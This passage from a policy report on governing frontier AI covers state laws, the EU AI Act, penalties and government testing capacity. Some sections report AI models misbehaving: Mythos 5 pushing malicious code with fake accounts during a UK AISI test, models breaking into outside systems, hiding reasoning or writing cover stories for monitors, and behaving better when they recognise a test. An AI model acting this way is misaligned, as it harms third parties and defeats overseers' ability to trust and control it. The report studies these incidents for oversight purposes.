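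Such a scale would also need responses between a request and a shutdown. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, then went straight to an order that removed it from the market. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid puts warnings and fines between these steps, but Commerce had no obvious way to fine Anthropic for weak safeguards or order it to repair them within a week.

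Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Until Congress creates such a process, the government can still use its export-control power. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the models of any lab that bypassed the voluntary review scheme. A lab can tell from this warning that it should cooperate, but not what test result would lead Commerce to restrict its next model.

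## What have US states and the European Union made binding?

Three US states and the European Union have put their requirements into laws that AI labs can read in advance, whereas Anthropic learned what the Commerce Department required of it from a letter. The state laws require labs to follow their own safety frameworks, but they don't give any official the power to stop a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act does give officials that power, but their only known formal steps so far have been requests for information.

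### How a lab's promise becomes a legal duty

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share "the same core regulatory template". A large lab must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state doesn't draft or approve the framework, but its attorney general can sue for a civil penalty if the lab publishes no framework, breaks the one it published, misleads people about its risks or its compliance, or fails to report a serious incident. Braithwaite called this kind of arrangement enforced self-regulation.

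Suppose a lab's framework promises that outside experts will spend two weeks testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons. If the lab skipped the tests, it would now be breaking California law, whereas before it would only have broken a promise. Falsely reporting that the tests had taken place would be another violation.

But if the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would have to show that the lab's testing was inappropriate. The laws therefore give a lab's lawyers a reason to remove specific promises. In 2025, before any of these laws took effect, Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks too loose to enforce.

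SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a lab's framework must cover. They include the lab's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its protection of model weights and its handling of risks from models that only its own staff use. But the lab has to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, so it could comply even if it set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. New York's version is a little stricter, because a lab must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

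A lab can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The law required Anthropic to explain the change publicly, which it did, but not to keep the promise.

The laws probably do more to help officials detect problems. A large lab must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it arranges another schedule. These summaries cover a period when outsiders usually know nothing about a model. California and Illinois also forbid labs from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. New York's legislators removed a similar protection from the RAISE Act, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

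### What the three state laws require

All three laws apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or have started to. The main duties, including the framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. CSIS, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that only three models had passed the computing threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Labs seldom publish how much computing they use to train a model, so the true number is probably higher.

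The table below draws on the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
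| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe it happened |
| **Deadline if lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Who receives the reports** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
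| **Independent audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Who can sue for it** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The reporting deadlines are short, but the laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A catastrophe counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

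OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. Without injuries, it had to be reported to California only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the test wasn't designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it didn't have to report the break-in.

New York's law also has a requirement that resembles a licence. From January 2027, no large lab may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. But the statement mainly covers the lab's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a lab could file one without proving anything about its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office's power to write regulations may matter more, because the office can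 consider further reporting requirements without returning to the legislature. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the final version of the law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made it the first state to require an independent annual audit of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law settles several questions that the September accord left open. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the lab must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving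 it.

The lab still chooses and pays its auditor, though. The auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the law and its own framework, so a lab with a weak framework could pass. The auditor must also assess the lab's internal controls in detail, which might reveal some weaknesses that a compliance check would miss.

Beier and MacCarthy (2026) note in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. OpenAI's support is hard to reconcile with Bores's accusation that the company tried to weaken or defeat audit proposals in other states.

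The gaps in these laws are mostly deliberate. According to CSIS, legislators in both California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation and then dropped the idea, in New York after fierce opposition. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required labs to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan contains that requirement.

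Nobody can enforce the New York and Illinois laws until January 2027. California's SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so only California's attorney general could have sued a lab under these state laws so far. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027. It will combine the reports and remove names, and the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders may still not be able to tell which lab reported what.

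### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The AI Act has two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks.

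The Act's stricter duties, for models with systemic risk, begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They apply whatever the developer's revenue, and the AI Office can extend them to a smaller model that it considers equally risky. Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2026, the lower threshold covered around fifteen more models than the American one.

A more important difference is that the Act requires the lab to reduce the risk, whatever its framework promises. A lab that perfectly follows a weak framework can comply with California's law but could still break the European one.

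That duty is too general for an engineer to act on, so a Code of Practice provides the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but labs that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way, as Mätzler explains. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. CSIS lists them as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would fit the five-day category far more easily than it would fit California's definition.

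The Code also requires outside evaluators unless a lab's model is similar to one already considered safe or the lab can't find suitable experts. Industry representatives argued that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Labs could often qualify for the exception for a shortage of experts, since so few people can do the work.

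### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office gained new powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand information, test a model, and make a lab reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the lab's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR.

These powers form something like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The Commission says it starts with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a lab's practices with the lab, and uses its formal powers only when talking isn't enough. The Commerce Department had no such middle steps when it wanted Anthropic to fix Fable 5, whereas the AI Office could have ordered a fix or threatened a fine.

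Labs also have procedural rights in Europe that Anthropic lacked in Washington. A regulation that came into force on 10 August governs how labs must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how proceedings open and close. It also covers a lab's written response to preliminary findings and its access to the case file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office may need the outside experts because its own evaluation unit is small. The procedural rights improve accuracy and fairness, but they will probably make a contested case much slower than the export order.

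On 2 August, the Commission and national authorities also gained the power to enforce the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation. New transparency rules that began to apply the same day require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and deepfakes to carry labels.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus had already postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the package also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The postponement didn't affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which come from a different part of the AI Act, as Lawfare's *How Much Power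 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out when the amendments were still a proposal.

Britain still had no comparable law when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November. Until Parliament passes the clause ministers tabled in October, UK AISI can test a model only if the lab agrees.

### The first test of the EU's powers

The summer's security incidents were an early test for the AI Office. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Reuters reported that Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

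The formal requests for information that followed in August covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler adds that providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their systemic-risk duties.

The Commission's public tone hardened in September, when a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that officials had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its independent scientific panel to discuss models escaping control, according to the European Commission's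 *AI scientific panel*.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

The Commission may still find that the law doesn't cover what happened. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the labs' testing. On their reading, a lab could let an unreleased model escape and attack another company without breaching the Act, although it might break other laws.

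The Commission has a reasonable reply, because the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks that stem from *developing* them. That duty would mean little if the exclusion covered everything before release. The exclusion also doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, although lawyers could argue over whether an accidental escape counts as such a test. The Commission can avoid the question as long as the labs answer its requests, but a lab that wanted to resist a fine would have good reason to raise it.

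### How large are the penalties?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. That is about $128,000 a minute. The largest penalty California can seek for one violation, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of revenue. New York and Illinois can seek $3 million for a repeat violation, or about 23 minutes of revenue. New York's $1,000 daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement equals about half a second of revenue.

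The EU's maximum is far higher. At its recent third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, and the 3% limit would be about $2 billion. But the Act bases the limit on turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic is growing fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had been the same, the Commission could fine it at most about $170 million in 2026, less than a day's sales at its recent rate.

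Whether fines of these sizes deter a violation depends on the expected penalty, given by the earlier formula p × q × F. Suppose that releasing a model a week early, without the promised tests, would raise Anthropic's sales for that week by 1%, or about $13 million. A $3 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to detect the violation and sue. A $170 million fine would, even if detection and action each had only a 50% chance, because the expected penalty would be about $42 million. But if the early release raised the week's sales by 5%, or $65 million, the gain would exceed that expected penalty.

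A lab that breaks these laws could be fined, and a lawsuit could also make embarrassing documents public. A lab that is trying to sell shares or win government contracts may care more about that publicity than about a $1 million fine. Penalties can also add up, although the three state laws don't spell out what counts as one violation. If a lab released five models without the promised tests, the attorney general might argue for five penalties and the lab for one.

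In Europe, losing the market is probably a stronger threat to labs than a fine. Fines are capped, but if the AI Office withdraws a model, the lab loses European sales for as long as the order lasts.

### Labs abroad and models that nobody can recall

Most of the leading labs are American, so the EU mainly regulates foreign companies. A lab based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission's influence over these labs depends on their wish to sell in Europe, so it has much less influence over a lab that can do without European customers or that keeps its most capable model away from them.

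Anthropic's Mythos showed the difficulty before the powers took effect. European institutions wanted access to the model to assess the threat it posed to their computer systems, but Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations. Anthropic declined one meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier saying the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

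A withdrawal order also applies only within the EU. If a model was good at cyberattacks and the AI Office removed it from the European market, a criminal on another continent could still use it to attack a European hospital.

US states have even less reach. New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Its attorney general might be able to sue a Chinese lab whose model New Yorkers use, but would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

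A lab that gives its models away might also earn less than $500 million. It would then be exempt from the framework requirement and the main civil penalties in all three states, however capable its models were. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

Recalling a model is hardest when its weights have been published. The lab can delete its own copy, and a cooperative hosting site might remove another, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running the model and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

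Officials therefore have to act before the weights are public. The state laws give them little chance to do so, because a lab may publish its report on a new model's risks when it releases the model. The EU is better placed because a lab must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and the Commission can evaluate a model before release, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But if the lawyers are right that the Act excludes development and testing, a lab could challenge that power during the only period when a recall is still possible.

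## Do public bodies have the people, money and tools to judge frontier models?

The Commerce Department forced two models offline in June, and the AI Office can now order a lab to withdraw a model. To use either power well, officials need to know which models are dangerous. UK AISI is the public body best equipped to find out, but it can't give orders to labs.

### Money and staff

Congress allotted CAISI "up to $10,000,000" for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, which follows congressional spending. In November the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gives its own funding as £66 million a year.

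IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated the staff, computing and programmes CAISI would need for the jobs the administration has given it. A minimal centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations and draft standards, but would skip many secondary tasks and have little time for industry or foreign partners. A properly equipped centre would cost $84 million.

| Budget | Amount per year |
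|---|---|
| CAISSI, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| CAISSI, fiscal year 2026, including a federal technology loan | About $15 million |
| CAISSI, White House request for fiscal year 2027 | $28 million |
| Minimal CAISSI, by IFP's estimate | $26 million |
| Equipped CAISSI, by IFP's estimate | $84 million |
| UK AISI | £66 million (about $80 million, going by the Associated Press's ratio) |

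Budget slides from NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, include the request for $28 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, told a House hearing in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The increase would take CAISSI's budget just past IFP's minimum and a third of the way to the equipped version. That version would cost roughly what Britain already spends.

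The labs spend far more than CAISSI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs exceeded its $17 billion in revenue. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of CAISSI's annual allocation in about an hour and a quarter. Much of that money pays for computing power rather than safety tests, and an inspector doesn't need to outspend the company it inspects. But CAISSI has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the labs.

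CAISI's budget also understates what the US government can do. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the leading role in a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but its assessment covers only cyber abilities, and outsiders can't check it.

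The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it has more than 100 technical staff and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The EU's AI Office had about 140 staff, including 36 in its evaluation unit when its powers took effect. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that around 18 models met the EU's computing threshold in May, which would give the unit about two people per model.

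CAISSI has had trouble keeping people. NIST as a whole had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISSI's director and left within a week. Officials reportedly pushed him out because of his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian report citing *The Washington Post*). His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

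The head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A test centre can continue its tests after losing a director, but after what reportedly happened to Burns, researchers at Anthropic and perhaps other labs have reason to wonder whether a job at CAISSI would last.

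Every government has difficulty matching AI labs' pay. Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, and experienced researchers at leading labs can earn several times that, partly in shares. UK AISI tries to compensate by offering early access to unreleased models and priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power.

Computing power also affects test results. In July UK AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model can try more approaches with a larger budget, so it may fail a short test only because it ran out of time.

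Some judgments also require classified information. To decide whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a cyberattack is dangerous, an evaluator has to compare it with what attackers can already do, some of which is classified. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and CAISSI can consult cleared experts elsewhere in the US government. The AI Office is worse placed because the EU leaves national security to its member states and has no equivalent of GCHQ or the NSA.

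### UK AISI's hardest test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into while testers watch. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) range that imitates a small company with weak defences. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

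UK AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for the model to find, and it followed many practices security experts recommend.

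From 10 to 13 November, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the range. The model broke in without human help in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports that the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

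The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be about 95% confident that its true success rate on this range is above 78%. But the conditions favoured the model. UK AISI had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real company's staff might notice an intruder within 15 hours. Switching off the safeguards was still sensible, because it shows what a criminal could do after stealing the model's weights or getting round its protections.

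The result also bears on OpenAI's rating of its own models. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before the Astra models came out, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for the first of them. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November.

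UK AISI concluded that its results support the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy is close to the second definition because the models had to find their own way into a protected network. It is weaker evidence for the first because a test on one simulated network can't show that a model would succeed against many real ones.

The test gave outsiders government evidence that GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities were as serious as OpenAI thought. It didn't show whether the model was safe to release, because that depends on how well the safeguards work, and the test deliberately left them out. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards in place. Finding a danger that a lab denied would also be a harder test of UK AISI's independence, since in this case it agreed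 with OpenAI.

The costs suggest that a testing body should spend more on building tests than on running them. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, probably a tiny fraction of the cost of the five months specialists spent building the range. The models then beat it at the first attempt. Since GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds every time, UK AISI can't use the same range to tell whether the next model is a better hacker, except perhaps by how fast it finishes. It will need people to build another range.

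### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI's own testing went wrong. Several models had been told to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and on 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system. The institute reviewed 122 runs and found that in 10 of them a model had acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which quotes the institute's August report. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

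In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The project didn't accept the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Neither model was on sale in the configuration the institute tested (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

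UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. It acknowledged that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. Internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that the institute has since improved its security, monitoring and isolation of test systems.

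The configuration doesn't fully explain what the models did, since Mythos 5 misbehaved in only 9 of its 43 runs. Researchers at the institute therefore recreated the exercise in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often. Anthropic called its model's conduct in the original incident "a severe form of dishonesty".

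XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Better training should make a model safer for its users, but a model that behaves well only because it has spotted a test may be no safer.

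Private evaluators have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. All four tests came from one outside partner, and the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anyone who tests dangerous abilities therefore needs security engineers as well as AI specialists, which adds to the costs of a centre as small as CAISSI.

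### What nobody can measure well yet

A larger budget would pay for more tests like Zero Energy, but it wouldn't immediately produce good tests of everything that worries governments. Breaking into a network is relatively easy to score, because the model either gets in or doesn't. Loss of control, in which a model acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it, is much harder to test for, because the evaluator has to find out what the model *will* do as well as what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as "still nascent".

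A model's worst behaviour may be too rare for tests to catch reliably. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. If customers gave the same model a million tasks a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. An evaluator could run more tests, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days with real tools, and those conditions are slow and expensive to imitate.

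Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main safeguard. It recommends relying more on releasing models in stages, watching them in use, handling incidents and making labs renew their authorisation. A government that followed this advice would need staff to monitor models for as long as anyone used them.

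Test results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, an evaluator will measure a rate of only 0.2%. The evaluator can't correct that figure without knowing how often the model recognised the test, and OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that a model's visible reasoning may not reveal this.

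The July incident suggests that believing it is being tested may also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 apparently attacked real people partly because it had persuaded itself that they weren't real. A lab could dismiss bad test results by saying that its model knew the exercise was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence, which seems right when a model's reasons for thinking the situation is artificial are as poor as Mythos 5's were.

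Governments also want to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, because a lab whose models improve their successors could move ahead faster than regulators expect. A test can measure how well a model writes research code, but not how much faster the lab is advancing. If coding takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half, a model that codes ten times faster makes the project only about 1.8 times faster. If the model also picks better experiments, the gain could be much larger. To measure the overall speedup, an outsider would need the lab's records of how it uses its staff, models and computing power, and would still have to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI.

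Funding research into better methods can help with these problems. But even if a government doubled its testing budget next year, both it and the lab that built a particular model might still be unable to tell whether that model would stay under human control.

### Ways to add expertise

Paying specialists more is the most direct way to recruit them. Fifty people at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year in salaries, which is twice CAISSI's allocation but less than Anthropic spends in three hours. The SEC has been able to pay above the normal federal scale since 2002, but its staff failed to catch Bernard Madoff, so higher pay doesn't guarantee that an agency will have the right skills or use them.

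Governments can also borrow people, as INPO does from the nuclear industry. AI specialists on loan would bring up-to-date knowledge that a career official might lack. But someone who will soon return to a lab has a reason to judge it leniently, and could learn its rivals' secrets. Barring borrowed staff from testing their employer's models and its competitors' would leave them with almost nothing to test, because there are so few frontier labs. Academics have fewer conflicts of interest, though most have never worked on the largest models.

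The United States already has federally funded research and development centres that can do secret work. These are privately run organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of the non-profit MITRE, that work mainly for the government. The director of the NSA both sets the cyber standard for frontier models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint some of the centres as independent assessors. They would assess the models, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

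The centres have secure buildings, technical staff and existing Pentagon contracts, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on the labs for money. They depend on the government instead, so they are better protected against pressure from a lab than from an administration. Adding an assessor would also take time. The voluntary review scheme gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it, and a ten-day assessment would use a third of that.

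The Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos, employ weapons scientists with security clearances and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. They are well suited to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. They have less of an advantage in judging whether a model is deceiving its testers.

Contractors can build tests that an agency lacks the staff to build. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. Experts wrote the questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses, to measure how much a model helps a novice. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as one that might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's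 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

CAISI chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. But the partnership began in February 2025, so its first test took about 20 months to appear. Scale also builds testing tools for private companies, and one of its executives told FedScoop that it could "easily" do the same for any other field the government cared about. The government needs enough experts of its own to tell whether a contractor's test is any good. UK AISI seems to have managed this with Zero Energy. A contractor helped build it, and another government body checked the design.

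Small agencies may be able to handle the volume of material only with AI tools. After break-ins by its models, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of the models' activity. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At five minutes each, people would have needed more than 400 working years to review them. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

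That is encouraging, but Anthropic's earlier search, which also relied on AI agents, had missed a set of records containing one of the four. A model might also overlook kinds of misconduct that it is prone to, or judge a model from the same family too leniently. An agency could guard against this by using models from several labs and by hiding known examples of misconduct among the records. If the tools found only 80 of 100 planted examples, officials would know not to treat a clean result as proof that nothing had happened.

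## How much does oversight depend on the labs' cooperation?

UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and without its cyber safeguards only because OpenAI agreed. Most government testing of frontier models also depends on the lab's agreement. The lab decides which version to share, when to share it, and what else to tell the testers about it.

### What evaluators need from a lab

A lab can give outside testers several kinds of access, and each answers different questions.

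| What the lab provides | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access, like a customer's | Whether the model on sale helps with dangerous requests | Whether a model that refuses could have helped |
| Access without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got round its protections | How well the protections work |
| Reasoning records, the notes a model writes as it works | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it recognised a test | Any reasoning the model doesn't write down |
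| Weights | What a thief could do by retraining the model, and what happens inside it as it runs | How the lab trained it |
| Training information | Whether the model had already seen the test questions, or earned rewards for cheating | How the finished model behaves |
| Staff time | Known faults, and likely explanations for odd results | Whatever the staff don't know or won't say |
| Notice of models used only inside the company | That there is a model to examine | Nearly everything else about it |

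Ordinary access is the easiest for labs to give, but evaluators can't use it to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one that usually refuses. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about making a pathogen, but its safeguards block 98% of such requests. An evaluator who asked all 100 would get about two answers and might conclude that the model knew very little. Someone who stole the weights and removed the safeguards would get 80 correct answers. Labs have therefore often given CAISI, the US testing centre now called CAISSI, versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors.

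Reasoning records help explain a model's conduct. UK AISI researchers used them to discover that Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. Google DeepMind (2025) describes monitoring these records as a complement to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. But the records may be getting less reliable. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites researchers who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

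An evaluator with the weights could examine the model directly and run tests that the lab couldn't watch, but would have to protect the weights from theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. Labs therefore have security as well as commercial reasons to keep their weights to themselves.

### The voluntary testing agreements

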